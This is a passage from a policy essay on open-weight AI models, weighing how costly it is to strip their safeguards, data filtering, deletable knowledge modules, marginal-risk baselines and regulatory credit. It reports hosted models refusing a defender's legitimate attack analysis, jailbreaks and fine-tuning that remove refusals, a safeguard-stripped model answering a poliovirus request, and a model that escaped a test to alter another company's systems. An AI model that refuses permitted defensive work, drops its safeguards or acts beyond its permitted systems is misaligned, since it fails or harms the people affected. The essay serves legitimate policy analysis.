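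The $200 figure is the cost of the computing that the safeguard withstood, so breaking it completely could cost more. The figure leaves out the cost of the data. O'Brien and colleagues used a ready-made collection of 24,453 documents that researchers must apply to download, and an attacker would have to assemble something similar. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that would be.

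The cost of breaking a safeguard also falls after a release. The essay calculates how much a safeguard must cost to break today for someone with $10,000 to be unable to break it for the next three years. If only computing gets cheaper, by a factor of 1.4 a year, the answer is $10,000 × 1.4³, or about $27,000. If better training methods also reduce the cost, the combined factor is about 4.2 a year and the answer is about $740,000; both figures are far above $200.

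Larger models could close some of the gap. The essay assumes that the cost of breaking a safeguard follows C = C₀ × (N/N₀)^k, where C₀ is the known cost for a model with N₀ parameters, N is the size of the new model, and k describes how fast the cost grows with size. Starting from $200 at 7 billion parameters, k would need these values to meet the three-year target:

| Size of model | If costs fall 1.4-fold a year | If costs fall 4.2-fold a year |
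|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 700 billion parameters | 1.1 | 1.8 |

The cost of a fine-tuning step is roughly proportional to model size, so k would be about 1 if large and small models needed the same number of steps. Attacking a filtered model of 700 billion parameters would then cost about $20,000 today and $7,300 in three years at the slower rate, which is below the target but not hopelessly far from it. If larger models relearn from fewer examples, k would be below 1 and the protection weaker.

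The faster rate is probably too pessimistic for this purpose because it measures how cheaply a developer can train a new model to a given standard. Someone attacking existing weights can't use improvements that require a new design. But the rate does limit how long any safeguard is useful, since undoing the safeguard becomes unnecessary once an adversary can train an equivalent model from scratch for less money.

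The author of the essay knew of no published measurements of how tamper resistance changes with model size. Research on modular training supplies some.

### Modules a developer can delete

A developer that filters virology out of its training data can't sell virology help to a vaccine laboratory unless it trains a second model, which is prohibitively expensive at the frontier. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for avoiding this problem, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). Most of the team work at AE Studio, a technology company, and they collaborated with Anthropic on the project.

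GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer of the model for each hazardous subject. When the model trains on general text, it learns in more or less the usual way. When it trains on virology, it can use its general knowledge to predict the next word, but most or all of the learning goes into the virology module. A developer could therefore delete that module before publishing the weights and keep the complete version on its own servers for customers it has vetted. The published weights would not contain a disabled virology module that someone could reactivate.

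The team tested the idea on an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised computer code. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject nearly as well as filtering it out of the training data, and general performance stayed close to that of a model trained on everything. Hostile fine-tuning recovered little of the removed knowledge in either the modular or the filtered model, but it almost fully reversed an "unlearning" method applied after training. This result, from a largely separate team, supports the finding in *Deep Ignorance* that filtering resists fine-tuning better than later suppression does.

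The researchers then trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They scored each by its compute ratio, which compares it with a model of the same size trained on all the data. A ratio of 0.5 in virology means the model predicts virology text as well as the full model did halfway through its training. In larger models, the ratio for a deleted subject was lower, and hostile fine-tuning recovered less of the deleted knowledge. Filtering showed the same trend.

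That is encouraging, but the ratio can fall even if larger models are no safer, because it compares each model with a full model of its own size, and large models learn much more in the same fraction of their training. Roland and colleagues state that in absolute terms the bigger models were still better at the subjects they had supposedly lost. A regulator worried about a fixed level of danger needs the absolute figure. The regulator also can't work out k from the ratio, because it measures how much knowledge came back, not how much an attacker would have to spend to recover it all.

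One possible advantage of GRAM over filtering is that it tolerates missing labels better. When the team removed the labels from half of the training data, the filter let all the unlabelled text through as harmless. With GRAM, much of the hazardous knowledge still ended up in the right module, and deleting that module removed more of that knowledge than filtering had. Developers label web-scale data imperfectly, so this could matter a great deal, although real labelling errors are probably less random than those in the experiment.

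According to AE Studio, which has an interest in the matter, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called modular training promising for open weights in July 2026. Anthropic has not used it in any of its own products. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the team did not test the method at frontier scale, and that it measured how well models predict text rather than how well they carry out real tasks. The team has also not yet worked out how to make a modular model follow instructions. Some dangerous abilities may be so closely tied to general knowledge that neither modules nor filters can separate them. Hacking is an obvious worry because defenders need many of the same skills.

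### Which claims earn credit now

On this evidence, a regulator could reasonably give the following credit:

| Developer's claim | Credit earned so far | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses harmful requests | None against people who alter the weights or download an altered copy | None needed: the failure is well established |
| Later training makes the model resist tampering | Several hundred steps at best, so almost none against anyone who can fine-tune | A defence that holds when a separate team attacks it repeatedly |
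| The developer filtered out a broad field of knowledge | About $200 of computing on a 7-billion-parameter model, if the attacker can't simply supply the facts | The same test on a large, fully trained model |
| The developer deleted a module | About the same as filtering, in experiments up to 5 billion parameters | Tests on real tasks with a model that follows instructions |

These safeguards can stop people who have little money, little knowledge of the field and no ready collection of the missing material. That group is worth stopping, especially in biology, where much of the concern is about novices. No published result justifies giving the safeguards credit against an expert team with a seven-figure budget, so the regulator still has to rely on worst-case testing for that threat.

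Most developers haven't tried to earn even the smaller amount of credit. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025. Six mentioned curating data for safety, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance. Only OpenAI reported what happened when testers tampered with its model, gpt-oss. A regulator can't give credit for undocumented work, though some of the other developers may have done more than they reported.

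Under this rule, Moonshot's filter for Kimi K3.1 Pro earns no credit for tamper resistance, because the company gave no figure for the cost of restoring the model's hacking skill. There is also little evidence for filtering in cybersecurity, and the *Deep Ignorance* result for biology can't substitute for a test.

The biggest models in these filtering and modular experiments had 5 to 7 billion parameters, while the largest frontier models have trillions. A developer could fill much of this gap in the evidence cheaply. If the cost of fine-tuning rises in proportion to model size, repeating the *Deep Ignorance* attack on a model with a trillion parameters would take about $30,000 of computing. Even with several repeats and a separate team to run them, the total would be a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop a leading model.

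## Requiring safeguards even if experts can remove them

A safeguard that experts can remove may still stop people who never try to get round it. Some people think that is reason enough to require one. They would make developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, even though anyone with the weights can undo the training.

### Opportunistic and determined misuse

A determined user has a harmful goal before choosing a model and will spend time or money to reach it. An opportunistic user does harm because it is easy, like a petty scammer who asks whatever chatbot is available for fake invoices. A careless user means no harm but may cause it, for example by giving an AI agent a badly worded task and not watching what it does.

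For everyday harms, stopping some of these people is plainly useful. If refusals prevent 30 per cent of equally costly scams, losses fall by about 30 per cent. For catastrophes, deterring most people barely changes the total risk where a few determined groups account for most of the danger. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 opportunistic users each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 1 per cent, and a safeguard that deters 62 of them cuts it to about 0.4 per cent. If there is also one determined group that the safeguard does not deter, with a 5 per cent chance of success, the total risk is 5.9 per cent without the safeguard and 5.4 per cent with it.

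An opportunistic user may never face the safeguard, because downloading a copy with the safeguard removed is no harder than downloading the original. But the user has to know that such copies exist and be willing to install one. Many people use an open-weight model through an app or workplace tool, which will include the model's refusals if the company that built it used the official version. Default safeguards therefore probably work best on people who did not choose the model themselves.

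### MacCarthy's comparison with other bans

In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) objects to a voluntary federal safety review that apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level whether or not they publish the weights.

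One of MacCarthy's examples is an accident during a cybersecurity test, in which Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through an outside tester's configuration error and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt that version from the same testing just because people will be able to download it.

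This is the strongest part of his case, because whether safeguards can be removed hardly matters for accidents. Muse Spark caused trouble without anyone removing anything from it. If a developer trains a model to stay within its permitted systems, the released weights retain that training, and people who use the model for honest work have no reason to remove it.

Deliberate misuse is a harder case. MacCarthy accepts that people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, sometimes in minutes. He recounts how Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit, told an altered Chinese model that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus. The model answered, but that alone does not show the answer would have worked.

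MacCarthy replies that closed models can lose their safeguards too, through fine-tuning or distillation (training another model on their outputs). That is true, but only the host of a closed model can reject a fine-tuning job or close a suspicious account.

His other reply is that governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material even though determined people evade the bans. The comparison shows that a rule can be worth having even if it doesn't stop everyone, but it is less helpful for predicting what a safeguard requirement would achieve.

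Those bans apply to the person who evades them, whereas a duty to include safeguards applies to the developer and not to the person who later removes them. A closer comparison is the child-resistant cap on a medicine bottle. Many countries require these caps even though adults can open them, but a cap doesn't make it safe to sell a dangerous drug to an adult who wants to misuse it.

Copying also weakens the comparison with guns. Police can seize a gun, and a smuggler has to move each one across a border, whereas weights are very easy to duplicate. Copyright is a closer comparison because films are also easy to copy. But a film studio loses only a little from each pirated copy, so patchy enforcement still protects most of its income. It is much less useful when one copy in the wrong hands could do enormous harm. Websites can detect known child abuse material by matching uploads against a list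 of files. Simple matching would catch exact copies of banned weights, but it would miss fine-tuned versions because even light fine-tuning changes the file.

MacCarthy expects that a ban on models that fail their assessments would work through the companies that host weights or rent out computers, such as Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He thinks it would drive dangerous models underground and make them unattractive to ordinary users. He concedes that US law cannot easily reach offshore hosts and proposes cooperation with China, using access to the American market as leverage.

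How well this would work depends on the size of the model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, so most people who want to run it have to rent chips from a cloud company, which can turn them away. But many small models run on a laptop, and no cloud company can stop people from using those.

MacCarthy also doesn't say which version of the model has to pass the assessment. If it is the shipped version, a dangerous model could pass by refusing the assessor's questions. If it is a version without safeguards, the safeguards can't affect the result. His argument is a good reason to require developers to include safeguards, but it gives a regulator no reason to approve a release because the model has them.

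### When a removable safeguard is worth its cost

Safeguards also get in the way of people doing legitimate work. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, weighs this cost against the benefit in a welfare model, a set of equations that adds up the gains and losses to society from each choice. A developer has an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence, and it can choose among four policies:

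- hosted access only
- early access for selected defenders, then public release
- open weights with default safeguards
- open weights with minimal restrictions

Commey considers three groups of users. Sophisticated adversaries can remove default safeguards, so he gives the safeguards no value against them. The safeguards might deter opportunistic adversaries. Refusals slow down defenders, who use the AI model to protect computer systems.

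In the simpler, linear version of the equations, open weights with safeguards beat open weights without them when:

(δm − βfd + b₁ − b₀) / ρ + (I₀ − I₁) > 0

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| m | Yearly harm from opportunistic misuse if there are no safeguards | 0.62 |
| δ | Share of that harm the safeguards prevent | 0.62 |
| d | Defensive strength that people gain from the AI model | 1.50 |
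| f | Share of that strength lost to friction, such as wrongful refusals | 0.13 |
| β | Harm prevented by each unit of defensive strength | 1 |
| b₁, b₀ | Other yearly benefits with and without safeguards | 0.34, 0.40 |
| I₁, I₀ | One-time loss from being unable to recall the weights, with and without safeguards | 0.38, 0.52 |
| ρ | Discount rate, which makes later years count for less | 0.35 |

The values come from Commey's baseline, which he describes as illustrative, except for β, which is assumed to be 1. With these numbers, the safeguards prevent 0.62 × 0.62 = 0.384 units of misuse a year. Friction reduces benefits by 0.13 × 1.50 = 0.195 units and the other lost benefits total 0.06, which leaves a net gain of about 0.13 a year. Dividing by ρ gives a total of 0.37 over all future years. Adding the 0.14 difference in one-time losses brings the total to 0.51, so the safeguards are worth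 including.

The answer is sensitive to friction. Using the same numbers, the share of opportunistic misuse that safeguards must prevent to break even is:

| Defensive strength lost to friction | If safeguards reduce the one-time loss by 0.14 | If they don't reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 33% | 41% |
| 26% | 65% | 73% |

The right-hand column may be more realistic. Commey assumes that a release with safeguards causes a smaller permanent loss, but it is hard to see why the loss would be much smaller if anyone can remove the safeguards later. However, the friction for defenders may also be smaller than he assumes, because skilled defenders can remove the safeguards too.

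The condition compares two ways of publishing weights, so a regulator cannot use it to decide whether to allow publication at all. Commey's full, nonlinear version compares all four policies. At the baseline, early access for defenders scores −1.07, open weights with safeguards −1.11, hosted access −1.46 and minimally restricted weights −1.96. Safeguards make a big difference if the weights will be released anyway, but releasing them now with safeguards scores almost the same as giving defenders early access.

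Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of inputs. Open weights with safeguards came first in 43.6 per cent of them and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 per cent, mostly where there was little misuse to deter. These percentages depend on the ranges that Commey chose and are not probabilities. With wider ranges, the share in which hosted access came first rose from 18.3 to 32.3 per cent, while the share for safeguarded weights fell to 33.4 per cent.

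### Who gains from a release

People who can already get a similar capability elsewhere gain little from a new release. Commey expresses each group's gain as q × e^(−λt), where q is how useful the AI model is to the group and λ is the yearly rate at which group members find an adequate substitute. The factor e^(−λt) is the chance that a member would still lack one after t years.

In one of his worked cases, the AI model is equally useful to attackers and defenders (q = 1), but defenders find substitutes much faster:

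| Group | λ | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one within a year | Capability added by release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.2 | 5 years | 18% | 0.82 |
| Defenders | 1.5 | 8 months | 78% | 0.22 |

The release adds about 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders. A similar imbalance could arise where defenders have special access to closed models. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave trusted defenders early use of Claude Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Publishing similar weights at that point would have added little to those defenders' capabilities and much more to attackers' capabilities. Default safeguards would not have changed this if, as Commey assumes, sophisticated attackers remove them.

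Safeguards can also hinder defenders. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's response team tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the job by running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own servers. It had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, so refusals during a live attack could have caused harmful delays.

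Opportunistic attackers have the fewest alternatives. If λ is close to zero for them, a release gives them almost the full value of the model. They are also the group that default safeguards are meant to stop, so it is important to know how many of them the safeguards stop.

Nobody knows. Commey lists six quantities that no one has measured:

- how long sophisticated attackers need to obtain an adequate substitute
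- how long defenders need, and what it costs them
- how long defenders take to turn access into working protection
- how many attackers only a public release would enable, and how much harm they would do
- how much extra defence comes from wider participation, and how cheaply each side turns capability into attack or protection
- how often hosted safeguards block legitimate defensive work, how long an exemption takes, and whether sensitive records can stay in the defender's hands

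The fourth of these is essentially m, which a regulator needs to work out whether the benefits of safeguards outweigh their drawbacks. Commey also assumes his values for δ and f. He recommends that evaluators measure deterrence of casual users separately from friction for legitimate users, because a single refusal rate mixes the two.

### What GLM-5.2 refused

Two organisations tested the safeguards on GLM-5.2 soon after Z.ai released it in June 2026. One was the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, which finished on 8 July. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release.

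CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It left the trained refusals in place and added no filters, as someone running a private copy might. It tested the American closed models with the filters their developers provide to the public. The comparison therefore shows what each kind of user would face, but it doesn't show which company trained its model better.

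The cybersecurity results depended on how obvious the request's purpose was. One test used 30 single questions on topics such as sabotage and writing attack code, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised aim. CAISI asked them plainly and then with the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of the questions either way, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

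In another test, the model received ten longer tasks with no openly malicious framing. Each task supplied a vulnerable version of the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and asked for the most powerful attack the model could build. GLM-5.2 never refused, even though each task allowed up to 300 messages. But on the full set of 41 such flaws, it achieved 21.4 per cent of the available goals, compared with 40.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2 per cent for Mythos Preview.

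These results suggest that GLM-5.2's training makes it refuse mainly when users state bad intentions. That would stop a careless user who announces a plan to attack someone, but not an opportunist who leaves the reason out. Z.ai could train the model to refuse all such work, but it would then also refuse security teams that build attacks to test their own systems. This change would raise both δ and f in Commey's condition, and nobody can say whether it would be worth it.

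GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI checked whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. A high score therefore means the safeguard failed, but the danger could still be small if the answers were wrong.

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, reached a harsher verdict. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cyber or dual-use biology (work with both peaceful and harmful applications). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its cyber test.

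The two sets of findings conflict less than they appear to. Both organisations found that GLM-5.2 would carry out offensive cyber work. CAISI saw refusals when it asked openly malicious questions, but SaferAI may not have asked any. The difference in biology probably also comes from the choice of questions, though the published account of SaferAI's work gives too little detail to be sure. The Claude result shows a safeguard that blocks offensive work and would perhaps also block a defender who needed the same thing.

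CAISI warned that its figures give only a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Its testers changed the prompts but not the weights, and changing the weights to remove refusals would make misuse easier. A poor result is therefore evidence of risk from any user, but a good result is reassuring only about users who run the model unmodified and try no prompts beyond those tested.

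### False assurance and double credit

The main objection to requiring removable safeguards is that people will give them too much credit. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, shows how this can happen. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks in August 2026 while it tested and strengthened the safety controls. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

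Of these three layers, only the training is released with the weights, and it may not hold up well. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in the result, but the success rates are high enough to suggest weak safeguards even allowing for some bias.

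If every opportunistic user tried such techniques, GLM-5.3's safeguards would stop at most 36 per cent of them, well below the 62 per cent in Commey's baseline. The real share could be higher, since many would not try them, or lower, since others will download an altered copy.

A regulator can also count the same safeguard twice. Suppose opportunistic users would do 100 units of harm with a model that refuses nothing, and refusals prevent 62 per cent of it, so the true figure is 38. An evaluator who tests the model with its refusals on will already have measured something close to 38. If the regulator then deducts another 62 per cent because the developer has "added safeguards", the estimate falls to about 14.

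Ordinary testing practice makes it easy to count refusals twice. When CAISI tested capability, it had the closed models' filters switched off but left the trained refusals on in every model. That probably made little difference to GLM-5.2's hacking scores, since the model never refused the exploit tasks. In a test of dangerous biology, the effect could be huge, as it was for gpt-oss, which scored zero on OpenAI's long biology questions only because it refused to answer them. A regulator who accepted that zero as a measure of capability and then gave extra credit for refusals would have made this mistake.

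Companies that build on open-weight models can make a similar mistake if they rely on the model's default safeguards and add no filter of their own. They could easily add one, such as Shieldstral, a small open-weight filter from the French developer Mistral that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. But a company that believes the model is already safe has less reason to look for one.

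None of this is a good reason to let developers leave safeguards out. If regulators misread refusal rates, dropping the refusals would prevent the misreading but also remove protection from everyone the refusals protect. It would be better to measure the danger of a version without safeguards, then deduct only for the opportunistic misuse that safeguards would prevent. The size of that deduction depends on δ, and until someone measures δ, a cautious regulator would require the safeguards but keep the deduction small.

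## Leaving release free unless added harm is shown

A rule that requires removable safeguards leaves open whether a developer may publish the weights at all. Many companies and researchers think developers should be free to publish them unless someone shows a good reason not to. On this view, whoever wants to restrict a release must show how much harm it would add to what people can already do, and a safeguard matters only if the model offers harmful help that people can't easily get elsewhere.

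### The case for openness

Reports in July 2026 suggested that US officials might stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The industry responded with Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counts 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and the Linux Foundation.

The signatories argue that open weights create competition among AI developers and among the firms that sell chips, cloud computing and applications. They also think it is dangerous to rely on a handful of closed models, because each is a single point of failure and a few providers end up controlling technology that everyone needs. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that people who hold the weights can set their own limits on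 what a model may do, whereas the developer of a closed model makes that decision alone.

These benefits are plausible but poorly measured. Kapoor and colleagues noted that the size of the economic gains was largely undocumented, and they doubted that open weights would do much to reduce concentration in the market for AI chips.

The letter also argues that open weights help safety because anyone can examine the model, find its flaws and develop safeguards for it, whereas closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. The signatories compare this with open-source software, which many people have made more secure by inspecting it. The comparison holds for finding flaws but is weaker for fixing them, because a developer can't make people replace a dangerous model with a corrected one.

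The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", and they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". If that means harms that have already happened, nobody could stop the first catastrophic release or recall it afterwards. A more defensible reading is that tests and other evidence must show that the harm is likely. In the United States, free-speech law may also limit the government's power to require a license for publication.

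The leading American labs are asking Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft of their models. In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 Manhattan Institute brief, Gupta, Fuller and Speer propose granting it to labs that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. They think developers often choose Chinese models because American releases are too irregular to plan around.

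Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation, so release would be normal but not automatic. The result would depend heavily on what the evaluators tested. A lab that had promised weights by a certain date would have a reason to prefer testing the model as shipped, with its refusals intact, over testing what an adversary could modify it to do.

### What marginal risk measures

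Someone who has to show added harm needs a way to measure it. Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step method for estimating marginal risk, and the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, also analysed marginal risks and benefits in a 2024 report. Kapoor and colleagues applied their method to the use of AI for finding flaws in software:

| Step | What the analyst has to establish | Answer for software flaws in 2024 |
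|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how | Lone hackers, small groups or states would search for flaws automatically |
| Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models | Attackers had long used automated tools, such as programs that feed software unexpected input until it fails |
| Existing defences | What already protects people | Layers of security, defenders' own searches, and rewards for reporting flaws |
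| Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add | No known case of criminals succeeding with an open model |
| Ease of defence | How well people could respond to the added risk | Defenders could use AI to extend their own search tools |
| Uncertainty | What the conclusion assumes | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and use them |

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. That was a fair reading of the evidence in early 2024, but the answers to the fourth and sixth steps have since changed. The US government's testers found that GLM-5.2 can turn some browser flaws into working attacks, and Provos reports in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* that the model carried out a complete exploit workflow. Defenders still have the best tools, partly because of programmes such as Project Glasswing, but their lead now depends on the gap between closed and open models. A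 regulator would have to redo the analysis for each generation of models.

The method does not always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues also applied it to fake sexual images of real people, which people had been making for years with Photoshop and simpler AI tools. One bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000. They still judged the marginal risk of open models considerable, because people could fine-tune a model to depict a particular person and then share it with others who had no technical skill. Many of the models ran on a phone or laptop, so keeping them out of circulation was not feasible. Websites could still remove the images and the models made to produce them.

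When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps, they found six incomplete. Four of the seven, on targeted phishing, hacking, disinformation and biological weapons, contained no evidence of marginal risk. The biological weapons study showed that an open model could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but such information was also on the public internet. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study may still be right, but it can't show by itself that open models add risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models.

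Kapoor and colleagues did not intend their method to decide releases on its own. It includes no way to weigh risks against benefits, and it covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

### How existing models change the value of a safeguard

Marginal risk sets an upper limit on what a safeguard can be worth. Let B be the expected yearly harm without the release, R the harm after a release with no safeguards, and δ the share of the added harm that a safeguard prevents. The safeguard is then worth δ(R − B). Here is a hypothetical safeguard that prevents half of the added harm in two different situations:

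| | Similar help already available | No similar help available |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without the release (B) | 100 | 20 |
| Harm after a release with no safeguards (R) | 104 | 104 |
| Added harm (R − B) | 4 | 84 |
| Harm the safeguard prevents | 2 | 42 |

The safeguard is equally durable in both columns but prevents 21 times as much harm in the second. A regulator who puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict release would therefore spend little time on tamper resistance in the first column. Those weights could be released even if the safeguard failed completely, as long as society could accept four more units of harm.

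The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* places biological, chemical and nuclear weapons in the first column. It argues that the hard parts of making such weapons are acquiring practical skill, getting laboratory access and materials, and avoiding detection, which a model's text does not supply. Closed models can already provide much of the same text, and foreign open models will stay available whatever the United States does.

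But a closed model counts toward the baseline only to the extent that attackers can get it to help them. FAR.AI found that the safeguards on Gemini 3.1 Pro were easy to get past, while those on Claude Fable 5 held. An open-weight model as capable as Fable 5 could therefore add a lot of harm even though Fable 5 has been on sale for months. The baseline can also fall. If Google strengthened Gemini's safeguards next week, an open-weight release that had seemed to add little harm would then add more.

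Attackers also have to know about the existing model and be willing to switch to it. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examine the claim that a company can safely weaken its protections when a rival's equally capable model has weaker ones. They question whether criminals would know which model was riskiest, and note that moving from a hosted model to an open one can take real effort. Attackers might also do more damage with two models that have different strengths than with either alone. Releasing a well-known American model could therefore add some harm even if an obscure model with the same abilities were already on Hugging Face.

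OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases. Wallace and colleagues attribute this to how little a developer can do after publishing weights. That reason is puzzling, because if nobody can correct a mistake, the total harm the model could do over its lifetime seems more important, and a comparison with what was available in August 2025 seems less important.

### How far open models trail closed ones

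The best public estimate of the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The institute found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with the six to ten months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

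AISI gave each model 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and cryptography. The tasks ranged from ones suited to someone with a technical background and little security experience to ones that called for at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The institute then looked for an earlier closed model with a similar success rate and counted the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

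The upper figure of seven months comes from longer tests on simulated networks. In one, a model has to complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which had come out just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier in hacking. The range of four to seven months therefore fairly describes how far the best open model at the time lagged, but it understates the lag of DeepSeek V4-Pro.

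AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. The simulated networks also had no one defending them. But AISI did not optimise its set-up for the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The results cover only cybersecurity, and the leading open models have changed since then. By September, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) listed GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 among the most capable, and Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in the autumn.

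A gap in months also doesn't measure how much less an open model can do. In April 2026, the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. The open model GLM-5.2 came out in June but matched a closed model from before those jumps. It was only four months behind, yet it achieved less than half as much as Mythos Preview on the US government's browser tests.

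A lower price can add harm even when two models are equally capable. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore attempt about 45 times as many such tasks with the open model. GLM-5.2's price advantage over Opus 4.6 was smaller, at $6.12 against $15.17.

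Supporters of free release can point out that attackers have already had months to use a closed model of the same ability. AISI more cautiously treats those months as time for defenders to prepare, with help from the best closed models, before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Dangers can also come to light during the delay. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues against holding open models back, but accepts that a frontier model's risks may be unfamiliar, while those of less advanced models are increasingly well understood. The case for releasing weights by default is therefore stronger for a model that trails the frontier than for one that leads it.

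### When each release becomes the next baseline

The choice of baseline can decide the result of a marginal-risk analysis. Moonshot said it aimed not to extend the frontier of cyber capability with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was far better at hacking than its predecessor. By that standard, a developer could publish any model that was no better at hacking than the best closed one, even if it was far better than the models people could already download.

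*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises whenever somebody releases a more dangerous one.

Suppose a regulator with a post-AI baseline allows any release that raises expected yearly harm by no more than 5 per cent, and every developer uses the full allowance. If the harm starts at 100 units, it grows like this:

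| Releases | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|
| 4 | 122 |
| 12 | 180 |
| 36 | 579 |

None of the 36 releases breaks the rule, but the fourth would fail if the baseline were fixed and the total allowance were 20 per cent.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open-weight release against the last a "slippery slope". Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that fails to notice the water heating up. The essay *Marginal risk is BS* adds that a developer can get past any limit on added risk by taking smaller steps. The number of developers matters too. If ten companies each add 1 per cent to the risk in a month, the total rises by about 10 per cent.

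Part of the problem is that the limit is stated as a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks, and recommends measuring added risk in absolute terms. An absolute limit would stop the allowance from growing with each release, but 36 small amounts would still add up.

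Supporters of marginal risk can reply that the table leaves out what defenders do in the meantime. If better defences cut the harm by 5 per cent after each release, the harm would be about 91 units after 36 releases, slightly lower than at the start. This correction is fair, and it is why Kapoor and colleagues include the ease of defence in their method. But the result then depends on how quickly defenders turn new tools into protection, which nobody has measured.

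A new release also doesn't always add much risk. If ten open-weight models are equally good at hacking, an attacker who already has one gains little from the other nine. This is a good argument for letting a developer publish a model that only equals existing ones, provided attackers already know and use those. It doesn't apply when each new model improves on the last, as open-weight developers' models have been doing.

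The most practical reply is that refusing one release may not keep the total down, because a government that blocks an American model cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a better one. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules that penalise open models would only hand the lead to other countries.

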